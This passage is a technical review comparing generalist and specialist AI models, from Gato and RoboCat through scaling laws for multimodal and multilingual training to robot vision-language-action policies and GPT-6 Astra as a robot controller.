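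Gato's best-known result involves a real robot arm. In all of Gato's stacking data, the arm put a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues recorded 500 human demonstrations of putting blue on green, totaling under three hours, and fine-tuned Gato on them and some simulated examples. The fine-tuned model succeeded 60 percent of the time. A network trained from random weights succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5 percent of the time. It usually moved to the blue block but almost never completed a stable stack.

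Pretraining clearly helped here, but this comparison cannot show whether its breadth mattered. In another experiment, run in simulation, Reed and colleagues took 364-million-parameter models pretrained on different data and fine-tuned each on stacking. The model pretrained only on stacking data did best overall. Most of the benefit in the blue-on-green test may therefore have come from the red-on-blue recordings, with little from Atari or text. Larger models in simulation generally needed fewer demonstrations to adapt, and the smallest was clearly the worst.

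### The specialists behind the generalist

Most of Gato's control data came from specialist agents. For each Atari game, DeepMind trained a separate reinforcement learning agent for 200 million steps and recorded episodes of its play. Other specialist agents supplied the recordings for Meta-World and the simulated bodies. The BabyAI data came from a hand-written program that solved the levels. DM Lab was a partial exception, since one agent trained jointly on 18 levels produced the data for all of them.

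Gato is thus largely a work of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate hundreds of specialist agents. It shows that a single network can store many specialists' skills, with some loss of quality. It cannot show that generalists make specialists unnecessary, because without the specialists there would have been little to imitate. A fair comparison of the cost of training Gato with the cost of training several hundred separate agents would therefore include those agents in Gato's total. A second generalist could reuse the recordings of their behavior without that expense.

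Gato can outperform an agent it learned from, as it did in block stacking after fine-tuning on 100 to 1,000 of that agent's episodes. But on Atari, the single-game agents still did better than Gato.

*SEAgent* (2025) reports an experiment that bears on whether this dependence is necessary or just the route DeepMind took. The experiment used agents that operate computer programs. Training one agent directly on all the programs gave worse results than training a specialist for each. The researchers then distilled the specialists into one model and continued its training across all the programs. This generalist, built from the specialists, beat both the directly trained generalist and the specialists combined.

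*One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes an agent that learned 26 Atari games in one network without copying specialists. It achieved a higher mean score than 26 single-game agents, but a lower median, partly because it did poorly on a few unusual games such as Private Eye. A few very high scores can raise a mean considerably, so the specialists may still be the better choice for a typical game. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that a generalist always needs specialists to copy.

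### Was it "all about scale now"?

The argument over Gato began within two days of its release. A columnist at The Next Web compared it to a games console that stores 600 games, arguing that it was a bundle of narrow models and that nothing in it pointed towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nando de Freitas, a senior author of the paper, replied on Twitter on 14 May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

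His full position was more nuanced than the slogan. He thought AGI would come from making models bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data. He saw no need for a separate theory of symbols, because he thought large networks could easily create and manipulate them. He also agreed with Sutton's lesson, though he found it sweet rather than bitter.

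The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, answered that Gato mixed moments of brilliance with complete incomprehension, like other large models of the time. One image generator could paint an astronaut on a horse but failed at a red cube on top of a blue one. Marcus thought such errors had persisted since the 1980s even as networks grew enormously, which suggested to him that something other than size was missing. He called Sutton only half right, because a method that works on some problems won't necessarily work on all of them. He also quoted a DeepMind researcher, Murray Shanahan, who saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scale alone would produce human-level generalisation.

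The paper's own experiments suggest that the console comparison is too harsh. Gato learned cartpole and assembly faster after training on other tasks, whereas a console with 600 games does not learn the next one faster. The comparison fits boxing fairly well. Shanahan's remark seems to me the fairest reading, if it is taken to be about Gato.

The sceptical case has held up poorly as a prediction about AI in general. In 2022 Marcus wrote that no AI was remotely close to reading an arbitrary text with real comprehension or reasoning through an arbitrary problem, and general models now do a great deal of both. He still held his view in February 2025, when he estimated that around half a trillion dollars had been invested in the scaling premise and repeated that he had long thought it unlikely to succeed (Marcus, 2025). But the progress does not vindicate Gato's recipe, because it came mainly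 from models trained first on vast amounts of text. *Game-TARS* notes that agent builders now usually start from such a pretrained model too. De Freitas's list, which included memory and new data, was also so broad that it is hard to name a technical advance it would have excluded.

### RoboCat: the same design with robot data

The following year, DeepMind researchers including several of Gato's designers trained a network only to control robot arms, using Gato's architecture and parameter count of 1.18 billion (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023, *RoboCat*). RoboCat covered 253 variations of tasks such as stacking, lifting and inserting objects, 240 in the main training and 13 through later fine-tuning. The component that turns images into tokens had trained on ordinary photographs and Atari screens as well as robot pictures.

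RoboCat receives a picture of the desired result instead of a demonstration. This makes failed attempts useful, because any episode is a successful example of reaching whatever state it ended in. It also allows a cycle of self-improvement. People operate the arm by remote control to record 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task. A copy of RoboCat fine-tunes on them, then practises the task on real robots. Recordings of the practice go into the training data for the next RoboCat. In a smaller test on four tasks, a model that also trained on practice recordings did better on every task than one trained only on the human demonstrations. The generalist was now producing some of its own training data, although through temporary specialist copies, and reinforcement learning specialists still supplied much of the simulated data.

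Because the two networks are so similar, comparing them helps show what Gato's training on games and text contributed to its robot skills. Across five sets of blocks, RoboCat stacked successfully 80 percent of the time on average, an imitation specialist 79 percent and Gato 78 percent. There were large differences on individual sets (on one, Gato reached 96 percent and RoboCat 68), but there is no sign in the averages that Gato's unrelated data helped or hurt much overall.

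On the blue-on-green task, a version of RoboCat with a smaller training set reached 88 percent success after 500 demonstrations, compared with 60 percent for Gato. This gap somewhat overstates RoboCat's advantage because, as Bousmalis and colleagues acknowledge, Gato had not trained on that set of objects, though it did have extra simulated episodes for fine-tuning.

Training on a variety of robotics tasks helped more clearly. The full RoboCat did better than the version trained on less data, even on the tasks that version had trained on, and it adapted faster to new ones. After practising lifting real fruit and vegetables, for instance, it learned more quickly to put fruit into a bowl. The model also had to be large enough to handle this variety. A version with 364 million parameters did about as well as single-task networks at stacking but worse at building towers, while the full-sized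 model beat them at building both towers and pyramids.

Sharing one model across tasks does not always improve performance, even when they are all robot tasks. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a set of policies specialised on subsets of 100 tasks succeeded 40.6 percent of the time, compared with 27.2 percent for a single shared model. Some of the specialists' advantage came from choosing the best saved version and settings for each task.

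## Training on many languages and media at once: when tasks compete and when they help

A larger network eases the competition between tasks that share it. What the tasks have in common determines whether they then only stop hurting each other or start to help. Gato's designers had only three model sizes to judge this from. Researchers working on languages, images and sound have trained hundreds of models on different data mixtures and fitted scaling laws to the results. A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and training data, so a developer can use one to estimate how much sharing will hurt performance before paying for a large run.

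### A scaling law for two kinds of data

*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports over 250 experiments on models with 8 million to 30 billion parameters. The experiments used seven kinds of data, or modalities: text, images, captioned images, speech, transcribed speech, computer code, and molecules written as strings of symbols. As with Gato, a single transformer processes all of them as one kind of sequence.

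They began with a standard law for a single kind of data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict every next word or sound. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents determine how fast these terms shrink as the model and data grow. For code, α is 0.37, so doubling the model size cuts the second term by about 23 percent. For images, α is 0.13, so doubling it cuts the term by only about 9 percent.

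When a model trains on two kinds of data in equal amounts, the law becomes

L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − C + A′/N^α′ + B′/D^β′

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two separate models, each as large as the shared one and trained on just one kind of data. Their average is the loss the shared model would have if the two kinds of data had no effect on each other. C is the most that training on both can reduce the loss, and it reflects the information the two kinds of data have in common. The last two terms are the loss added by competition, and D in these terms is the total number of tokens from both kinds of data. The constants are different for each pair of data types.

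The benefit C stays the same at every model size, while the harm from competition shrinks as the model and its data grow. Joint training starts to help when that harm falls below C, a point Aghajanyan and colleagues call the competition barrier.

The paper does not include the fitted constants for each pair, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose C is 0.2, A′ and B′ are both 40, both exponents are 0.25, and the training data contain 25.6 billion tokens.

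| Parameters | Cost from limited size | Cost from limited data | Greatest possible help | Effect of sharing on average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.30 |
| 1.6 billion | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| 25.6 billion | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 410 billion | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

Sharing hurts the two smaller models, breaks even at 25.6 billion parameters and helps the largest model. A 5.1-billion-parameter model could also break even, but it would need 410 billion tokens and about three times as much computation. At 1.6 billion parameters, the harm from limited size alone cancels out all the possible benefit, so no amount of data would be enough.

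Aghajanyan and colleagues did this calculation with their real constants for speech and text to find the combination of size and data that reaches the barrier with the least compute. They got 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. This was more than four times the size of the largest model they had used to fit the law, which had 6.7 billion parameters. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and compared it with models of the same size trained on speech alone or text alone. The shared model crossed the barrier as predicted, and it performed better on average than the two separate models, which together had twice as many parameters.

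This is good evidence for the law, but it comes from one large run on a favourable pair, since speech and text both consist of words. The law also predicts an average, so speech or text could still be worse off, like French in the translation example. The model was trained on very little data for its size. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on roughly a hundred times as many tokens. According to the formula, more data would have increased the benefit of sharing.

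When two kinds of data competed during training, a shared model's average performance improved smoothly, but its performance on one kind could stall for long stretches while the other improved. In one run of a model with 2.7 billion parameters, speech prediction stopped improving for about 15,000 training steps. Larger models stalled less, probably because they had enough capacity to improve at everything at once.

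### Text, images and sound in one model

Developers can avoid much of this competition by training the parts separately. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) notes that most models that handle pictures and text attach a pretrained image network to a pretrained language model. But the two parts learned from different data with different objectives, which limits how closely they can work together. "Native" multimodal models instead train on pictures and text together from the start.

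*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports 268 experiments on native training with text, images and audio. The models had between 457 million and 8.3 billion parameters and used a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains 16 small networks, called experts. A router picks two of them for each token, and one further expert processes every token. The three media used the same experts and continued to compete for them, although in principle the design allows some experts to specialise in images and others in text.

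This law predicts the loss on each medium separately, while the 2023 law predicts an average. It keeps the standard formula but replaces the model's size, N, with an effective size, N × exp(c × (1 − h)). Here h is the medium's share of the training tokens and c measures how much sharing the model with other media hurts performance on that medium. For text, c is −0.46. If text makes up a tenth of the mixture, the model's effective size for text is exp(−0.46 × 0.9), or 66 percent, of its actual size. The law adjusts the amount of data similarly, using a coefficient for the effect of each medium on each of the others. A negative coefficient means the other medium makes the data less useful.

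| Medium | Effective model size at a tenth of the mixture | Effect of text | Effect of images | Effect of audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66% | n/a | −0.56 | About 0 |
| Images | 47% | −0.58 | n/a | About 0 |
| Audio | 19% | −0.10 | −0.80 | n/a |

When a model trains on several media at once, audio suffers most and harms the others least. In a mixture that is half images, an audio token contributes about a third less than it would in training on audio alone. Repeating scarce recordings or pictures does little to make up for this. A third pass over the same audio gave 43 percent of the benefit of a pass over new audio, and a third pass over the same images gave 23 percent of the benefit of new ones.

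The negative effect of text on images combines two opposite results. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the law separately to image understanding and image generation, text helped understanding (+0.40) but hurt generation (−0.72). They tested understanding by having the model predict a caption's words from the image, so it is unsurprising that practice with words helped. Predicting an image's tokens makes little use of that practice. It can therefore be misleading to ask whether two media help each other without specifying the task.

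The law predicted losses well when Khandelwal and colleagues tested it on three runs that they had not used to fit it, including one with 12.6 billion parameters. Eight of the nine predictions were within 2.6 percent of the actual losses. But the law has no counterpart to C in the 2023 law. If a medium's coefficients are all negative, a larger model and more data reduce the harm from sharing but never turn it into a benefit. The 2023 law allows for that change, and this one mostly doesn't. The experiments don't show which law is right at large scale, because all the 2026 models were smaller than the size at which Aghajanyan and colleagues found that speech and text begin to help each other. The model sizes are only roughly comparable, since the designs differ.

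### The curse of multilinguality

Languages are simpler to compare than media because the model is always predicting text. Adding languages to a model of fixed size tends to worsen its predictions in each of them, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *ATLAS* with 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their web text covered more than 400 languages, and they tested the models on 48.

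Longpre and colleagues also measured how much training on one language helps with another. To find the effect of Portuguese on Spanish, for example, they would train one model on 42 billion tokens of Spanish and record its loss. They would then train a second model on equal amounts of Spanish and Portuguese and count how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss on Spanish. If it needed 84 billion, it had trained on as much Spanish as the first model, so Portuguese had made no difference and the score is 0. If it needed 63 billion, the score is +0.5, and if it needed 105 billion, the score is −0.5. They measured 80 of the 1,444 pairs in their table directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

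Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. A shared script mattered more than a shared language family, perhaps because the model can reuse the same word pieces. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Both averages are negative, so a typical pair of languages competed at this model size of 2 billion parameters.

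The benefit was often one-sided, as in the Breton and French example. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much help it received in return, although close relatives such as French and Spanish helped each other about equally. English lost the most efficiency from multilingual training because it gained less from other languages than they gained from it.

For models that divide their training equally among K languages, Longpre and colleagues fitted the law

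L = L∞ + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

where L∞ is the loss that no model can remove and D is the number of tokens per language. They found that φ is 0.11 and ψ is −0.04. The positive φ means that each added language takes up some of the model's capacity. The negative ψ means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the model learns some of what it needs from the others. Competition and help are therefore both present, and the balance depends on whether the model is short of capacity or of data.

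Suppose a developer wants to cover four times as many languages without making any of the existing ones worse. Under the law, the developer should use 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which is 32 percent less text per language. The computation rises by a factor of about 3.8. Training three more models like the first, each for a different group of languages, would instead bring the totals to four times the computation and four times the parameters. The shared model therefore needs slightly less computation to train, about a third of the storage, and less text in each language. But because it is larger than each separate model, it takes more computation to run on any given sentence.

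The saving in text matters most for languages that have little of it, but the law is also least certain for those languages. It assumes equal amounts of text in every language and ignores repetition, while a real model has to train on the same small supply of Swahili text many times.

Longpre and colleagues also trained models with 2 billion parameters on a single language, starting either from random weights or from a multilingual model. The models with the multilingual start performed better at first, but those that started from random weights caught up after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and then overtook them. The multilingual start therefore helped only while training on the target language was limited. Longpre and colleagues do not clearly explain why it eventually became a disadvantage.

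### When a generalist can match every specialist

All of these penalties come from models with limited size and data. A generalist without such limits can match every specialist, according to the theorem described earlier from *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. For example, a model might answer questions about the weather in a place where half of all days are dry, a quarter are rainy and a quarter are snowy.

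A specialist that only advises people whether to wear a waterproof coat can treat rain and snow as the same thing, because the advice is the same. If someone then asks it whether the roads are white, it can't tell on wet days, so its best option is to give each answer a probability of 50 percent, for a loss of 0.69. Half of all days are wet, so its average loss is about 0.35. A generalist trained on both questions that reaches the lowest possible loss must distinguish rain from snow, and it does as well as the specialist on coats and better on roads.

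The proof starts from the fact that a model's excess loss on a mixture of tasks is the average of its excess losses on the individual tasks. None of those can be negative, so if the average is zero, each of them must be zero.

The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of relevant states, that the same fixed weights handle every task, and that the mixture includes all the tasks in question. It also assumes that the model makes the best possible predictions from the information in its internal representation. Most importantly, it assumes that the generalist has already reached the lowest possible loss. The paper states that it does not prove that training a real network will reach that loss.

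A finite model may have too little capacity to keep every distinction that the mixture requires. Its best possible loss is then above the minimum, and a specialist of the same size may do better on its own task because it needs fewer distinctions. A generalist whose average loss is close to the minimum can still do badly on one task. For example, an average excess loss of 0.01 over 100 equally weighted tasks could come entirely from a single task with an excess loss of 1. A model may also retain a distinction but fail to use it when it answers. Writing out intermediate steps can help with this, but if the distinction is missing from the weights, the model needs more training.

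A model under pressure to stay simple will tend to give up the distinctions that improve its predictions least. Which distinctions it keeps therefore depends on its training data, as an experiment in the same paper shows. A very small transformer learned to predict code in Lisp, a programming language that relies heavily on brackets. When the training code had no brackets, the model predicted valid code no better than code with its brackets scrambled. When a tenth of the training code kept its brackets, the model's loss was 0.46 higher on scrambled code than on valid code, and when all of it did, the difference was 0.78. The model learned to check brackets without being specifically trained to, because doing so had become useful for predicting the next token.

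### Training the specialists first

A generalist may fall short of the specialists even when its network is large enough for all the tasks, because training on them together can be a poor way to learn them. This happened in *SEAgent*, the experiment with agents that operate computer programs, which used a code editor, an image editor, a media player, a word processor and a presentation program. Every agent started from the same pretrained model with 7 billion parameters and practised by reinforcement learning, with a second model judging each step.

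| Agent | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.3% |
| Five specialists, one per program | 32.2% |
| One agent trained directly on all five programs | 30.6% |
| The specialists distilled into one agent | 27.9% |
| The distilled agent after more practice on all five | 34.5% |

For the distillation, the researchers collected 3,500 successful attempts by the specialists and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. Imitation alone gave a worse agent than direct training did. The combined agent overtook the specialists only after another round of reinforcement learning, which put it ahead in all five programs.

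The final agent had 7 billion parameters, the same number as the agent trained directly on everything. Since that was enough to hold all five skills at a higher level, a lack of capacity cannot explain why direct training did worse. The researchers report that the directly trained agent struggled to learn in several programs at once. The interference seems to have arisen during learning, much like the stalls in the speech-and-text models, and starting from the specialists' recordings avoided part of it.

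However, the combined agent also benefited from more training in total, and the researchers did not give the specialists or the directly trained agent the same amount of extra practice. Extra practice would probably not have helped the specialists much, because their progress had levelled off after three rounds. The disadvantage of direct training was also small, at 1.6 points on average, and in the image editor the directly trained agent beat the specialist by 39.7 percent to 38.5. Still, the disadvantage is unlikely to be pure chance, because the researchers also tried two older reinforcement learning methods on the same programs, and the specialists did slightly better than a single agent trained on everything with both, by 21.8 percent to 21.0 and by 21.8 to 19.6.

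## Robots: shared policies against policies trained for one task

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. For years researchers trained a separate policy for each task on each robot. Data were scarce because someone usually had to steer the robot by hand to record each example. Pooling recordings should help, as French helped Breton, if the robots and tasks have enough in common. Gato matched a specialist at stacking blocks, which showed only that sharing need not hurt performance. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment collaboration pooled recordings from many laboratories and many types of robot, and such mixed data have since become the usual starting point.

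### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text from the web. This network can find a mug in a photograph and interpret an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", but it cannot move a robot's arm. Developers add a smaller network, the action expert, which takes the larger network's activations as input and outputs movements. They then train the combined model on recordings of robots at work.

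*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this type from the company Physical Intelligence. Its vision-language part is Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, and its action expert has 860 million. The model receives up to four camera views, some recent frames from each, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction. It outputs a chunk of 50 movement commands, or one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a newer chunk.

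Learning an average movement would fail whenever there are two good ways to act. If half the recordings show an arm passing a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the cup. Most recent action experts therefore learn by flow matching, which turns random noise into one complete path. In the notation of *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, training mixes a recorded movement A with noise ε:

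A_τ = (1 − τ)A + τε

Here τ runs from 0 (the pure recording) to 1 (pure noise), and the network learns to predict the direction ε − A. If a recorded joint command is 0.4 and the noise is 1.0, the halfway mixture is 0.7 and the correct direction is 0.6. Subtracting half of 0.6 from 0.7 recovers 0.4. On the robot, the network starts from fresh noise and takes a few such steps (five for π0.7). Different noise can lead to the left-hand path or the right-hand one, but seldom to their average.

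Training on robot data might also damage what the vision-language model learned earlier. π0.7 does not use the action expert's errors to update the vision-language model's weights. Instead, that model learns about movement by predicting movements written as tokens, much as Gato did.

A VLA that a developer tunes for one task is therefore narrow only in its last stage of training, like the version of Olmo 3 whose last stage used only mathematics. Most comparisons in robotics are between two ways of completing a broad model's training.

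### Labelled prompts in π0.7

Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on good and bad demonstrations, failed attempts, recordings of its earlier models, other groups' robot datasets, first-person videos of people doing tasks, and material from the web. A model that imitated all of this equally would be mediocre, so the developers labeled the robot recordings.

A training prompt for peeling vegetables, for instance, names the task and the current step (picking up the peeler). It also gives the recording's length (8,000 time steps), a quality score of 5 out of 5, a note that the robot made no mistake, and the type of control. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about 15 percent of the recordings of that task exceeded. Training randomly omits parts of the prompt, so the model can also work without them.

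Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry. They ranked human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30, 50 or 80 percent, or on all of them, each with and without labels. With labels, results kept improving as data was added, even though the average demonstration got worse, whereas adding the poorer demonstrations without labels could make the model worse. Contradictory examples caused the harm in this case, and the labels prevented it without a larger network.

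The prompt can also include pictures of what the cameras should see a few seconds later. A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters draws these pictures. It was trained on web images and video before it was trained on any robot data. The pictures matter most when the robot data are misleading. For example, the recordings showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but never the reverse. When Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to do the reverse, it succeeded only with the generated pictures.

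### Matching the specialists with their help

Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to tune separate copies of an older model, π0.6, to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. A single π0.7 model, not tuned for any of these tasks, performed about as well as each specialist. It also built more boxes per hour and folded more laundry when the items were most varied. On other tasks, such as peeling vegetables and replacing a bin bag, it performed nearly as well as specialists that the company had tuned by imitation.

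The specialists contributed to this result, because π0.7's training data include recordings that the π0.6 specialists produced during their reinforcement learning. π0.7 is therefore partly a distillation of them, as Gato was of its single-game agents. When Ai and colleagues trained a version without any recordings of models working on their own, it did worse on all of the espresso, box and laundry tasks, mainly because it was slower. Some of the excluded recordings came from other models, so exactly how much the specialists contributed is unknown.

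The comparison was also uneven because the specialists came from an older model, while π0.7 had a newer design and more data. A fairer comparison would have included a copy of π0.7 tuned only to make espresso, but Ai and colleagues did not test one. Their result shows that a new generalist can replace the previous generation of specialists, which is valuable to a company that would otherwise maintain a model for every task, but it does not show that specialising no longer improves performance.

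### New tasks and an unfamiliar robot

Most of the folding data came from small, light robots with two arms. Ai and colleagues tried the same skill on a pair of UR5e arms, industrial machines that are heavier and have a longer reach and a different gripper. They had collected no laundry data on these arms. With the generated pictures, π0.7 folded the shirt in 80 percent of attempts.

For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours steering robots by remote control, tried the same task. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e before, and each had three attempts without practice. They succeeded 80.6 percent of the time and scored 90.9 percent for partial progress, against 85.6 for π0.7. (Thirty pass-or-fail attempts cannot give exactly 80.6 percent, so the count or the scoring must have differed a little from the description.) With so few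 attempts, the test could easily have missed a real difference of several points. π0.7 also matched only the operators' first attempts at folding a shirt with this robot, and they would presumably have improved with practice.

On the UR5e, π0.7 picked up the cloth differently from how people often had in the training demonstrations on the light robots. They often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it, while π0.7 brought the gripper straight down, which suits the position of the UR5e's arms better.

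Ai and colleagues also tested whether the variety of the data explained the success on new tasks. They trained one version without the 20 percent of the robot data that contained the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20 percent, so both had the same amount of data. They tried both on short tasks for which the company had collected no data, from a set that included spinning a desk fan and wiping a pair of headphones. The version without the diverse data did much worse on every task. I find this more convincing than Gato's experiments with removed tasks, where the broader models also had more data. But this experiment changed only the variety of the robot data, so it doesn't show whether chess or legal text would help a robot.

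π0.7 still needed step-by-step instructions for longer jobs. Telling it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer did not work, because such jobs take up to five minutes and have many stages, but a person could talk it through the task one instruction at a time. Ai and colleagues then trained a second model to give those instructions, without recording any new movements, and the robot did roughly as well as it had with the person.

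The robots generally succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, and often more than 90 percent of the time on familiar tasks. But Ai and colleagues doubt that anyone can be certain which tasks were unfamiliar. They had not deliberately collected data for those tasks, but a dataset this large may contain a related skill under a different label or as an incidental part of another task. For example, their robots had never loaded an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in datasets from elsewhere.

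They argue that the distinction hardly matters in practice, because this sort of generalisation consists of recombining known skills. That is a good answer for someone who wants a robot to do kitchen work. The distinction matters more when asking how far training carries over to other domains, since a model that only recombines skills is limited by the skills in its data. A robot can combine opening, gripping and placing to do many kitchen jobs, but not to do anything outside manual work.

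### Learning from videos of people

People do far more manual work than robots, and a lot of it is on video, but a video of a hand contains no motor commands. *Being-H0.5* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on 16,000 hours of first-person human video, 14,000 hours of recordings from 30 types of robot, and the equivalent of 5,000 hours of general image and text data.

Carelessly mixing data from different robots causes negative transfer, because the same number may close the gripper on one robot and bend the elbow on another. Being-H0.5 gives every number a fixed meaning by dividing the output into slots for arm joints, fingers, a moving base and other parts. It translates human hand movements into the same slots, and each robot uses only the slots for the parts it has. When the model is later adapted to several robots, each slot has its own small set of weights,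 and a robot's data change only the weights for the slots it uses. Two robots with the same arm but different hands therefore share what they learn about the arm, and neither overwrites what the other has learned about its hand. This design reduces interference between robots, which is usually done by using a larger network.

The team tested the model on five robots, from a simple arm with a gripper to a humanoid upper body with 31 movable joints. They collected 30 to 60 minutes of demonstrations for each task. The people running the trials did not know which model was controlling the robot. The "generalist" was a single copy of the model tuned on all five robots together. The "specialist" was a copy tuned on all of one robot's tasks, so even it was fairly broad.

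On all five robots, Being-H0.5 outperformed π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model that the team had tuned on the same demonstrations. Human video may explain part of the difference, but the models also differ in architecture and robot data. The generalist also sometimes completed a task on a robot without any training data for that task on that robot. The paper describes this as a non-zero success rate, which could mean a single success, so it is much weaker evidence of transfer between robots than π0.7's shirt folding.

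### When the specialists stayed ahead

A November 2026 result suggests the opposite. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports on A²-WLA, a VLA with about 2 billion parameters in its vision-language part. The researchers tested it on BEHAVIOR 2026, a benchmark of 100 simulated household tasks, such as setting the table or installing a modem. Human demonstrations of these tasks average almost six minutes.

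This is the source of the earlier comparison between a collection of models trained on subsets of the tasks and one model trained on all of them. The main score is the share of a task's goals that the robot achieves, so a robot that puts away three of four toys earns 0.75. The collection averaged 0.6040 and the shared model 0.4597. The collection completed at least one of its ten attempts on 80 of the tasks, and the shared model did so on 70.

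Specialisation accounts for only part of this gap, since the researchers also picked the model and settings for each task. Even models trained on identical data would score somewhat differently on each task, so choosing among them would raise the overall score without any specialisation. The specialists also needed much more storage. The collection that led by 0.5755 to 0.4522 on the first 50 tasks consisted of 25 sets of weights.

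Another experiment in the paper shows that much of these specialists' performance came from broad training. The researchers trained several policies on 12 of the 100 tasks. One that started from an ordinary vision-language model scored 0.2167 and completed 13 percent of its attempts, while one that started from weights already trained on movements from all 100 tasks scored 0.4846 and completed 40 percent. The second policy had more training in total, and the 100 tasks included the 12, so variety alone cannot explain the whole improvement. Still, the researchers started all their later versions from the broadly trained weights, and they suggest keeping a shared core with smaller specialised parts for different kinds of movement.

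π0.7 and A²-WLA may disagree because their shared models learned from different teachers. π0.7 could imitate successful runs by specialists that had practised for themselves. The shared A²-WLA model learned from human demonstrations, 200 for each task. The paper proposes distilling its specialists into one model but has not tested the idea. *SEAgent*'s results with computer programs suggest that it could close much of the gap, particularly if the combined model then practised on its own.

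### GPT-6 Astra as a robot policy

All of these models were trained on recordings of robots. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a general language model could control a robot with no robot policy in between and no further training. They used the simulated part of *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that tests policies in simulation and on real robot arms and has a public ranking.

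On each turn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received three colour camera images and the positions of the robot's two arms. It replied with a target position, angle or opening for one gripper or both. Software with no learned parts worked out how the joints should move. After the robot moved, Astra received new images and a measurement of how far the gripper was from the target. It could take up to 100 turns per attempt. It had no ready-made commands such as "pick up", which would have solved part of the task.

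Astra averaged a 22.48 percent success rate over 42 tasks, with 50 attempts at each. It outperformed all 40 public robot policies, the best of which, DM0.5, averaged 19.34 percent. The average gives equal weight to five categories of task, and results differed greatly between them.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best of the 40 policies in that category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.50% | 10.95% | 17.00% |
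| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 20.42% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% | 32.25% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 47.44% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% | 4.42% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% | 24.31% |

The last column is calculated from the published scores. Choosing the best public robot policy for each category would give slightly better results than Astra, but identifying those policies would require running the tests first. No single robot policy came close to Astra's range.

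Astra did best where the robot has to work out what to do. It succeeded in 60 percent of attempts to arrange digits into the largest possible number and 40 percent of attempts to solve an equation with blocks, while the best public policies managed 4.7 percent and zero. It did worst where the movement itself is difficult. It never managed to insert tubes into a rack, while the best policy succeeded 59 percent of the time. In a task that involves picking out the mahjong tiles that match an opponent's play, Astra could identify the right tile but failed all 50 attempts, while the best policy succeeded in 90 percent. When Astra tried to build a tower, it sometimes knocked over blocks already standing.

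Astra did worse when Zhang and colleagues gave it a successful example from a different arrangement of the same task. Its success rate over 340 attempts fell from 22.9 percent to 17.9 percent, and a written description of the example lowered it to 12.9 percent. The researchers suggest that Astra may already have understood the tasks and lacked only precision, which an example cannot supply. They also suggest that it may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new scene.

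Other general models did not match these results. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.88 percent of the time with the same controls, and DeepSeek-Flash succeeded 1.92 percent of the time in a smaller test. The difference between the two OpenAI models shows that a general model can suddenly become competitive where specialised policies had led. Outsiders cannot check whether Astra's training data included robot recordings or material about the benchmark, so the improvement may not have come entirely from better general ability.

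Astra's lead over DM0.5 is also only about three points and comes from a single run. The language models received an extra description of each task and how the benchmark scores it, which the robot policies did not have when they were ranked. But Astra had no depth measurements and could only move from one target to the next, which makes continuous contact difficult, so some of its failures at precise work may be due to the controls. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found a similar pattern when Astra controlled the arms directly in ten of the tasks. Astra succeeded in 26 percent of attempts overall. It sorted objects every time but never built a tower or matched tiles, though it had only five attempts at each task.

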